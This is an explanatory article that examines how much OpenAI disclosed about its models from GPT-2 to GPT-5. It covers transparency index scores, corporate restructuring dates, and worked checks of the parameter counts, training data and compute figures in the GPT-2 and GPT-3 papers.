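# What OpenAI disclosed about its models from GPT-2 to GPT-5

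## OpenAI, its models and the documents published with them

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. By June 2026 it was a company valued at $852 billion and had filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

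OpenAI released many language models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5 in 2025. It disclosed the size and design of the early models but withheld nearly all of that information for GPT-4. From 2022 on, it published more and more about risks and safeguards.

### How a language model works, and what an outsider might want to know

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It works in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability it gives to a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product, with one factor for each step:

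P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model computes these probabilities by doing arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers. People usually call these numbers parameters when counting them and weights when referring to the values themselves, as in a file that someone could copy. The architecture is the plan for the arithmetic, which sets out which numbers are multiplied together and in what order.

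In pre-training, a cluster of computers runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue a text but is not a very good assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of material, such as example answers or answers that human raters preferred, and accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI added reasoning models, the "o-series", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

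Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, ties several of these quantities together. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. A developer that publishes any two of the three figures has, roughly, published the third. (The rule needs care with designs that use only part of their weights for each token. There the number that counts is the parameters in use.)

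Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model. Most of OpenAI's customers never get the weights. They use ChatGPT or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send text to a model on OpenAI's or Microsoft's servers and get text back. In August 2025, however, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that wanted to run them on their own machines.

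To reproduce a model, an outsider needs to know nearly everything about it, including its architecture, size, data and training settings. Checking a company's claim about a model requires less information. If the company reports that its model passed an exam, the reader mainly needs to know whether the questions were in the training data, since a model trained on the answers can repeat them. The model's size and training compute also help show whether a better score came from a better method or just a larger training run.

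Readers judging a model's dangers need different information about how it was tested, including what the testers tried, how hard they tried, whether the safeguards were on, and whether they tested the version that was released. The model's size helps a little too, because it suggests who else could build a similar model and how soon. A novelist or newspaper that suspects the model was trained on its work needs a list of training sources and has no use for a parameter count. A company can therefore disclose a great deal that helps one of these readers and nothing that helps another. Rivals and people who want to misuse the model can read the same documents, and most arguments for withholding information start from that fact.

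### The documents

OpenAI's publications about its models come in a handful of forms.

- A research paper sets out a method and its results for other researchers, ideally in enough detail for them to repeat the work.
- A technical report is a developer's own paper on a model, usually without peer review. It need not contain enough for anyone to reproduce the model.
- A model card is a short standard document that gives a model's intended uses, evaluation results and limits.
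- A system card is OpenAI's longer document on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model together with the product around it. Later system cards also give results under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding on release.
- An addendum extends an existing system card to a new version or feature.
- A launch post is the announcement on OpenAI's website, typically a mixture of product description, benchmark scores and terms of access.

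These types of document overlap, and some models have no document of their own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to its models, contains two examples from 2025. The entry for o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, refers readers to the o3 system card for safety details, explaining that the underlying model is the same. The entry for GPT-4.1 mini says that the evaluation results were in the launch post and the detailed safety results were on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. A missing system card therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI published nothing. But a web page that the company can revise at any time is weaker evidence of what it had disclosed on launch day than a dated document.

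### The models and their launch dates

The table gives the day on which people outside OpenAI could first use each model, or download it in the case of GPT-2.

| Model | First available | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | A small version first; the largest followed in November 2019 |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | Through an API, by invitation; the research paper came out two weeks earlier |
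| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30 November 2022 | A chatbot built on a model of the GPT-3.5 series |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | In ChatGPT for paying users; API by waiting list |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Handles text, images and sound |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | As o1-preview, the first reasoning model; the full o1 followed on 5 December |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Labelled a research preview |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | API only at first |
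| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Reasoning model, launched together with the smaller o4-mini |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Became the default in ChatGPT |

Model numbers do not always follow release order: GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5. Some models also have more than one possible launch date. GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT on 14 May 2025, a month after developers got it through the API, and counting from the May date makes its documents look a month more prompt than they were. For o1, the choice between the preview and the full version moves the date by twelve weeks. The GPT-5 entry in the release notes is undated and sits between entries of 5 August and 12 September 2025, so the exact day has to come from another source.

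The name GPT-5 covers more than one model. OpenAI describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a "single auto-switching system", and paying users could choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking. A question such as how many parameters GPT-5 has may therefore not have a single answer, even inside the company.

OpenAI has since removed most of these models from ChatGPT. It withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in February 2026, and announced in May that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 in June and o3 in August. Each time, it said the API was not changing for the time being, so developers could still run their own tests. Once OpenAI also removes a model from the API, outsiders have only the documents and the results of their earlier tests, unless OpenAI has released the model's weights.

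### Changes in the company

OpenAI's legal form, its control or its main investor terms changed, or came up for change, on these dates:

- **11 December 2015.** OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit research company, with $1 billion in pledges from its backers.
- **11 March 2019.** OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board, and limited the returns of its first investors to 100 times their investment.
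- **22 July 2019.** Microsoft put in $1 billion and became the exclusive cloud provider, in a deal that OpenAI (2019) tied to the licensing of some of its technology.
- **23 January 2023.** Microsoft made a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar" investment, in the words of OpenAI (2023).
- **17 to 29 November 2023.** The nonprofit's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as OpenAI (2023) announced, and he formally returned twelve days later with a new board in place.
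- **27 December 2024.** OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.
- **5 May 2025.** OpenAI (2025) kept the plan for a public benefit corporation but decided that the nonprofit would stay in control of it.
- **28 October 2025.** The recapitalization closed, as board chair Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, still in control of the business.

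Two of these events, the proposal of December 2024 and the decision of May 2025, announced intentions and changed nothing in law on the day. Under the December plan, the new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" while the nonprofit took up charitable work in fields such as health care and education. In May the board partly reversed the plan, dropping this division of roles after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. If either announcement affected what OpenAI published about its models, it must have done so by changing what managers and investors expected.

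In November 2023, by contrast, control of OpenAI changed but its legal form did not. The board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He also lost his seat on the board, and Greg Brockman stepped down as its chairman, which left four directors: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. By the following Tuesday there was an agreement in principle for Altman's return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, dates the formal reinstatement to 29 November. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo had a seat on the new board, alongside Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, as Altman and Taylor told the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

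The clearest change in the recapitalization was to the investors' terms. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the caps on profit were removed and that every holder now has ordinary shares. Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. Under the legal documents, the nonprofit has controlled the business throughout, so an argument that OpenAI disclosed less because the nonprofit lost control would have to show that it lost influence in practice.

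The list also omits Microsoft's 2021 investment, which OpenAI's post of January 2023 mentions only in passing. Microsoft gave no figure for its 2023 investment, but Quartz's *The companies are building AI models at scale* repeats an estimate of $10 billion from the news site Semafor.

A more serious omission from the list may be the start of commercial sales, which was not a structural change. In March 2019 OpenAI described its work as "new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that July it still said that building a product "would mean changing our focus". In its December 2024 post, it said that by 2020 it needed to show that its technology could earn revenue, "so we built our first product". A company with something to sell has a reason to guard its methods whatever its legal form, and OpenAI first had this reason between two of the dates on the list.

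### Steps, steady decline, or neither

OpenAI's disclosure may have fallen in steps, with the company publishing less about the next model after each change in its structure. It may instead have declined steadily, in much the same way as it would have under any structure. Both accounts could also be wrong if, for example, OpenAI came to publish less about how it built its models and more about the harm they could do.

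The dates give the step story some plausibility, since GPT-4 appeared fifty days after Microsoft's investment of January 2023, but such coincidences could easily arise by chance. The ten models in the table have nine gaps between launches, and five of those gaps contain at least one transition from the list (six if the 2021 investment counts). A drop in disclosure at a random point in the series would therefore have a better than even chance of coming just after a transition. A document published a few weeks after a deal may also reflect decisions made well before it.

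OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, before it had a for-profit company. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), a personal blog post drafted the day after the capped-profit announcement, dates the model to a month before that announcement. OpenAI was therefore still a nonprofit when it decided what to hold back about GPT-2, although it may already have been planning the change. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, almost three months before the recapitalization closed. The plan for the new share structure was public by then but had not taken effect, so the completed recapitalization cannot explain what OpenAI disclosed at any launch from GPT-2 to GPT-5.

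## Deciding what to count as disclosure

A company can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it made the model. People often sort AI models into open and closed by whether anyone can download the weights, and by that test almost everything from OpenAI since GPT-3 is closed. But the test doesn't measure how much else a company discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates how much AI companies tell the public about their foundation models, the large, general models on which people build other products. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights, yet they scored only 32 and 26 out of 100. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses and does not publish its weights, scored 72.

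### A seven-item checklist

It is more useful to score several kinds of information separately, with 2 for full disclosure, 1 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

| Item | 2: full | 1: partial | 0: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Anyone can download the weights of the full model and code to run it | Weights of a smaller version only, or code without weights | Access only through a product or API |
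| Architecture and size | Parameter count, and a design detailed enough to rebuild | One of the two, or a specific fact about the design | Neither, or only the general family of design |
| Training data | Named sources, with the size or share of each | Some named sources, the total amount, or the mix by type | General categories only |
| Training compute and hardware | Number of operations, and the type and number of chips | One of the two, or figures from which a reader can work out the compute | Neither |
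| Capability results | Scores on named tests, with the test conditions and a check for test questions in the training data | Scores without one or both of these | Examples or general claims |
| Risk tests and safeguards | Measured results, the method, the version tested, and how well the safeguards worked | Some of these | General assurances |
| Timing | Capability results and risk results both public by the day outsiders could first use the model | Only one of them | Neither |

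Only what the developer published counts as disclosure. Leaks and outside estimates don't count, even if they inform the public. For the first six items, we count anything published within a year of launch, so a late document published within that year still earns points for its content and loses points only under timing.

Every item has awkward cases. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so its weights would score 1 on launch day and 2 by the end of the year. The one-year window makes it a 2. (The gpt-oss weights add nothing to GPT-5's score, because they belong to different models.)

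On architecture, OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style model", in a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the index team's item-by-item assessment of GPT-4. This description scores 0 because nearly all large language models belong to the Transformer family of designs. A partial score requires a detail that differs between these models, such as the number of layers or whether the model uses only some of its weights for each token.

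The same passage describes the training data as a mixture of publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. This scores 0 on the checklist. It does reveal that OpenAI licensed some of its data, but "publicly available" could cover most of the web, and a novelist can't tell from the description whether her book was in the training set. The index team gave no point for the wording in 2024, under a rule that a company must break its sources down in some meaningful way. For o3, OpenAI added a third category, information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the 2025 assessment of o3, gave no point for that description either, and it also scores 0 on the checklist. Anyone who prefers a 1 should give it to every model described in this way, which makes the fall in score from GPT-3 to GPT-4 smaller.

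Companies sometimes publish a ratio instead of an amount. When the index team asked about the stages of o3's training, OpenAI pointed to its claim to have "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". This scores 0 for compute because readers can't calculate the amount without the starting figure, which OpenAI did not publish. If it had, the claim would score 1.

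Capability results can come from a model that nobody outside OpenAI can use. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 71% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software engineering tasks, but it tested a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. The result counts as disclosed because OpenAI identified the version. Customers can't learn from it how the product would score, so on its own it supports a 1.

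Risk tests are often hard to score because OpenAI names its outside testers but not the terms on which they worked. It named the US AI Safety Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and three private groups (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs) as testers of o3, but didn't disclose whether any money changed hands or who controlled publication of the results. The index team gave one point for the names and withheld another because the terms were missing. Partial credit seems right on the checklist too. Some of OpenAI's own results for o3 come closer to a 2. For example, it wrote that its monitor for dangerous biology requests caught 98.7% of a test set and missed four requests, so a reader can work out that the set held about 300.

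Timing is hard to judge for a page that OpenAI can revise, such as the Safety Evaluations Hub. The cautious choice is to count the page as disclosure from the date of its earliest archived copy.

### Choices that change the answer

The seven scores add up to a total out of 14, but it would be a mistake to treat the total as neutral.

The first four items cover how the company built the model, and the next two cover what the model can do and what harm it might cause. With equal weights, a company that publishes all of its engineering and no tests gets 8 points, while one that publishes all of its tests on time and no engineering gets 6. These disclosures would serve different readers, so it is better to report the item scores separately, or at most to add up the first four as a measure of technical disclosure and report the sixth alongside that total as a measure of risk disclosure.

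Page count is a poor guide to how much a document discloses. A long document can leave out the parameter count, which would take up half a line. In 2025 OpenAI answered three of the index team's questions about data processing with sentences from the o3 system card, including the claim that its pipeline "includes rigorous filtering". All three answers scored 0 because Stanford CRFM found no substantive information in them. A longer system card may well contain more tests, but the reader has to check whether each one is informative.

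Information that a company gives privately to auditors or governments is harder to classify. Before o3's launch, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the American and British institutes, and an early version of the safeguards to the British one. This may do more for safety than publication would, since government testers can try things that OpenAI would not want to publish. But the public can't check the testing or tell whether it was thorough. Private sharing therefore scores nothing by itself, but it counts under risk tests once somebody publishes who did the testing and what they found. The index team is a little more generous. On one of its 2025 questions, it gives a point to a company that names an independent organisation with direct access to its training data, even if nobody else can see the data.

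### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best existing measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published its third edition in December 2025. The index has 100 yes/no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. The "upstream" indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing. The "model" indicators cover its properties, abilities, risks and release, and the "downstream" indicators cover its use and the company's policies.

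In the 2025 edition, each participating company chose its flagship model in consultation with the team and had four weeks to write a report answering every question. The team wrote the reports itself for six important companies that didn't take part. Two team members then scored each answer independently. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the other 138 by discussion, Wan and colleagues report. Each company saw its provisional scores and could dispute them or supply more information, and the average score rose by almost 10 points at this stage.

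A company's score therefore depends partly on how hard it works on its answers, and small gaps between companies don't mean much. OpenAI, which wrote its own report, finished six points behind Google. It also finished eleven points behind Anthropic, but effort is a less convincing explanation for that gap because Anthropic didn't submit a report.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's score | OpenAI's place among six |
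|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | GPT-4 | 48 | 2nd |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | GPT-4 | 49 | 4th |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | o3 | 35 | 5th |

The six companies in all three editions are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, attributes changes including OpenAI's fall from second to second-to-last to "major changes in transparency practices". The middle row of the table complicates this. OpenAI lost two of its three places in 2024, when its own score rose by a point but AI21 Labs and Anthropic overtook it. In 2025 Google and Amazon also passed it, while Meta dropped below it. OpenAI's fall in rank therefore reflects changes in the other companies' scores more than its fall in score does.

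### Where OpenAI gained and lost points

In 2024 OpenAI got 7 of the 32 upstream points, 20 of the 33 model points and 22 of the 35 downstream points. In 2025 it got 1 of 34, 13 of 30 and 21 of 36. Nearly all of the loss was in the upstream and model groups. The table pairs the main questions that can be compared across the two assessments.

| Topic | GPT-4, May 2024 | o3, December 2025 | Reason for the difference |
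|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | 1 | 0 | OpenAI disclosed less |
| Purpose of each stage | 1 | 0 | OpenAI disclosed less |
| Who supplied the hardware | 1 | 0 | OpenAI named Microsoft Azure for GPT-4 and nobody for o3 |
| Protections for data workers | 1 | 0 | No information for o3; the new question also asks about pay and location |
| Filtering and cleaning of data | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | The new questions require a complete account |
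| Types of input and output | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Now part of a single question that also covers size and architecture |
| Description of capabilities | 1 | 0 | The new question asks which capabilities OpenAI trained for |
| Repeatable capability tests | 1 | 0 | The new question requires open code and prompts for every test |
| Measured risk results | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | OpenAI disclosed more |
| Rules for deciding on release | 0 | 1 | The Preparedness Framework sets risk thresholds |
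| Measured effect of safeguards | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Model size, data sources, amount of data, training compute | 0 | 0 | No change |

The first five rows account for all seven upstream points OpenAI had in 2024. It lost all seven in 2025, and its only upstream point that year came from a new question about the name of its web crawler and how website owners can block it.

The scoring probably doesn't explain three of those seven losses. The questions about training stages and their purpose are worded the same in both assessments, and the one about hardware has barely changed. OpenAI had described pre-training, fine-tuning on human feedback and some further steering for GPT-4, but for o3 it offered the sentence about an extra order of magnitude. These questions concern the training method, which the seven-item checklist leaves out, so the checklist would not show this decline.

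The three points for data filtering are different. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 described a filter for erotic text and the removal of some personal information. Its o3 system card also mentioned filtering out personal information and explicit material, but in less detail. Partial descriptions were enough to earn the points in 2024, but in 2025 the team required a description of the whole process. GPT-4 would probably have lost these points too under the 2025 rules.

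OpenAI's gains were in risk disclosure. In 2024 the index team judged that OpenAI's tests for harm were not rigorous enough for a point. In 2025 OpenAI was one of four companies, out of thirteen, to get the point for publishing measured risk results at release, and one of three to publish figures on how well its safeguards worked. The newer rules were not obviously easier, so this looks like a real improvement.

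The last row matters most for OpenAI's longer history. The index began seven months after GPT-4 launched, when OpenAI had already stopped publishing these facts, and a score can't fall below 0. The team never scored GPT-2 or GPT-3. For the 2025 edition, OpenAI selected o3, its flagship model as of May 2025, before GPT-5 came out. The three editions so far cover two of the ten models from GPT-2 to GPT-5, so they can't show whether OpenAI's technical disclosure fell suddenly or gradually before GPT-4.

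### Why the editions are not like for like

The 100 indicators stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but the way of gathering answers changed. In 2023 the team searched for public information. In 2024 it asked the companies to submit reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of that rise to the new method.

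OpenAI used this opportunity to disclose very little. The 2024 assessment of OpenAI marks one answer out of 100 as a new disclosure, about ways of detecting text written by GPT-4. OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn its earlier detector because it wasn't accurate enough, and implied that it had no way to detect GPT-4's output. It got a point for this because the rules give one to any company that admits to having no such mechanism. Its scores of 48 and 49 are therefore based on almost the same public record. The average rose from 37 to 58 between the two assessments, which makes OpenAI seem to have become more secretive even though its disclosures had barely changed.

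In 2025 the team kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. It made some indicators stricter because companies had been earning points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". The set of companies also changed. Only 7 of the 23 that the team contacted submitted reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before, and 4 of the 13 in the final ranking were new. Without those four, all of which scored poorly, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

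The yes/no format also gives no credit for partial technical disclosure. In 2024 a company could earn a point for disclosing its model's size alone. In 2025 it had to disclose the size, architecture, components, input types and output types to earn a single point. If OpenAI had published o3's parameter count and nothing else about its design, the company's score would still have been 35. It earned a full point for publishing its terms of use.

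## Reading the record from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

To learn how much OpenAI disclosed before the transparency index began, one has to read the papers. They give enough detail to redo some of the calculations and, in a few places, find a mistake.

### GPT-2: the method without the weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a research paper and a blog post. The paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), described four models and kept the name GPT-2 for the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters. It gave each model's number of layers and width (how many numbers the model uses to represent one token as it passes through the layers). It also gave the vocabulary size (50,257 tokens), the maximum input length (1,024 tokens) and the changes to the design of the first GPT model.

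An outsider can check the parameter counts from these figures. A layer in this kind of Transformer has about 12 × width² parameters. A third of them belong to the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest to a step that processes each token separately. The model also needs one row of parameters for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the text, so

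parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² + (vocabulary + text length) × width

| Weights released in 2019 | Layers | Width | Parameters in the paper | Parameters by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million |
| May | 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million |
| August | 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 773 million |
| November | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | 1,557 million |

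The GPT-2 paper's parameter counts are all a little too low. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that the largest model had 1,558 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, lists the other three at 124, 355 and 774 million. The error hardly matters in itself, but readers could find it only because OpenAI had published the models' design as well as the totals.

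OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a new collection of web pages. Radford and colleagues followed every outgoing link on Reddit, a discussion site, that had received at least 3 "karma", a score based on users' votes. They dropped links from after December 2017, removed duplicates and took out all Wikipedia pages, because many tests of language models use Wikipedia text. This left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI didn't publish the collection at launch but released part of it in May. Anyone able to download web pages in bulk could build a similar collection by following the same rules. Without access to all of WebText, a writer could still search Reddit for links to her work.

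The paper discloses much less about training. Radford and colleagues didn't report how many tokens the models were trained on or what hardware they used. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) by hand for each model but published none of the values. The only hint about the hardware is in the acknowledgements, which thank Google employees for help with "training infrastructure".

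In May 2020, the GPT-3 paper put GPT-2's training compute at "tens of petaflop/s-days". A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, ten to a hundred petaflop/s-days would be enough to train GPT-2 on roughly 90 to 930 billion tokens. WebText probably held only about 10 billion, assuming four characters to a token, so the model must have been trained on the collection many times over. The compute figure came fifteen months after launch, too late to count under the checklist's one-year limit.

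### Why OpenAI held back the weights

When OpenAI launched GPT-2, it withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of every version except the smallest. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the launch post, explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI cited its 2018 Charter, which had warned that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

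OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions over several months while watching for misuse. It also shared the two largest versions with outside partners. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

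OpenAI found little misuse in those nine months. It monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. According to Solaiman and colleagues, people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but these discussions had declined by mid-May and those involved showed little technical understanding. They found no direct misuse in public forums. They could say much less about governments and other well-resourced groups, which are harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

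The partners' experiments gave more cause for concern. In work for Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had versions of GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and asked people whether the results were credible. About 66% found the text from the 355-million-parameter version credible. The figure was around 75% for the two larger versions, statistically similar to the figure for real Times articles. The researchers had picked the three or four most readable outputs from every twenty, so the result applies to a propagandist who has time to select outputs. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. This gave some reassurance about the last release, since the 774-million version was already public.

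A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and found that it could produce ideologically consistent text. OpenAI built a detector that recognized text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. An earlier, simpler detector had done worse, and its accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, as a spammer might.

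MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought the decision to withhold the largest GPT-2 model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The absence of misuse by November doesn't settle whether the danger was overstated, because the largest model wasn't public during those months. Better evidence came half a year after its full release, when the GPT-3 paper reported no successful malicious deployments. The professional threat analysts OpenAI consulted saw no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups. This evidence also comes from OpenAI and has the same blind spots as before, but it suggests that the fears about GPT-2 were too high.

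Another, more practical objection was that withholding the weights couldn't achieve much, because OpenAI had already published most of the method for producing them. According to VentureBeat, by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with five organizations that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich replicated the model and decided not to publish it, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues eventually accepted the objection, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results anyway.

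### GPT-3: what the paper made possible

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, came out in May 2020. It describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. A single table gives the layers, width, attention settings, batch size and learning rate of all eight. Because the paper covers so many sizes, an outsider could see how performance improved with scale and estimate what a larger model might do.

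The formula that exposes the errors in the GPT-2 paper also works for GPT-3. The largest model has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context length of 2,048 tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the formula gives 174.6 billion parameters, exactly the number in an appendix to the paper. The width of 5,140 that the table lists for the 13-billion-parameter model is probably a misprint. It would give 12.95 billion parameters, but the appendix lists 12.85 billion, which fits a width of 5,120.

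Somebody rebuilding GPT-3 would still have to guess a few details. For example, in some layers each token can draw on only a limited band of earlier tokens, but Brown and colleagues don't give the band's width. They describe this pattern as similar to the Sparse Transformer, another OpenAI design.

OpenAI was almost as open about the training data. The last column of this table gives the number of passes over each collection, recalculated from its size and its share of the 300 billion tokens.

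| Collection | Tokens | Share of training | Passes, as published | Passes, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Rounding accounts for all the differences except the one for WebText2. A 22% share would be 66 billion tokens, or three and a half readings of the collection, so at least one of its three published figures must be off. (A share of about 18% would fit.)

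Each collection's share of the training data isn't proportional to its size because OpenAI sampled the collections it considered better more often. WebText2, an enlarged WebText, holds less than 4% of the available tokens but supplied about a fifth of the training data. OpenAI also took 41 monthly instalments, from 2016 to 2019, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI then trained a simple classifier to distinguish raw web pages from text it trusted, such as WebText and Wikipedia, and kept mostly the pages that resembled the trusted text. The paper gives the formula for selecting these pages.

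Books1 and Books2 are the main gap in what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues call them "two internet-based books corpora" and give no titles, publishers or websites. Together they supplied 16% of the training tokens, about 48 billion. An engineer assembling a similar mixture could probably do well enough with other books, but a novelist can't tell from the table whether OpenAI used her work.

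OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but never GPT-3's, so outsiders could examine only the earlier model directly. They could send text to GPT-3 if OpenAI gave them access to the API, and with enough money they could use the GPT-3 paper to train a similar model.

### Working out GPT-3's training compute

With the parameter count and the number of training tokens, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives GPT-3's training compute directly:

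6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Brown and colleagues have 3.14 × 10²³, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, because they start from 174.6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

They also show where the six comes from. To predict a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also involves working backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. The total is 2 + 4 = 6. The calculation leaves out part of the attention step, which typically adds less than 10%, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher than 3.14 × 10²³, possibly by far more than the difference between 3.14 and 3.15.

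The compute calculation needs no correction for unused parameters, because OpenAI confirms in the appendix that GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token. If OpenAI had withheld the number of training tokens, readers could have estimated the compute only roughly from the size of the data, because the model was trained on some collections three times and on less than half of others.

The paper is less complete about the hardware. OpenAI used Nvidia V100 chips on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Brown and colleagues don't report how many chips they used or for how long, so a reader can calculate the amount of arithmetic but can only estimate the time and cost.

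### Test questions in the training data

Radford and colleagues checked GPT-2's training data, WebText, for eight-word runs from the tests. On average, 3.2% of the runs in the standard language-modelling tests also appeared in WebText. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, removing every overlapping example lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug made their filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered this after training, decided that retraining the model would cost too much, and instead measured how the overlap affected its scores. For each test, they removed every example that shared a run of words with the training data (13 words for most tests, fewer where the examples were short). Then they compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" examples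 with its score on the whole test.

In a quarter of the tests, more than half of the examples had some overlap, but removing those examples barely changed most scores. Often the training data contained a passage from Wikipedia but not the question or answer that went with it, so the overlap gave the model little help. Two results looked more doubtful, and the paper marks them with asterisks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the analysis flagged 29% of the examples, and the score on the rest was three percentage points lower. On the Winograd test, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, OpenAI found 132 of the 273 examples in the training data, in a different format. The paper leaves out several other tests because nearly all of their text was in the training data.

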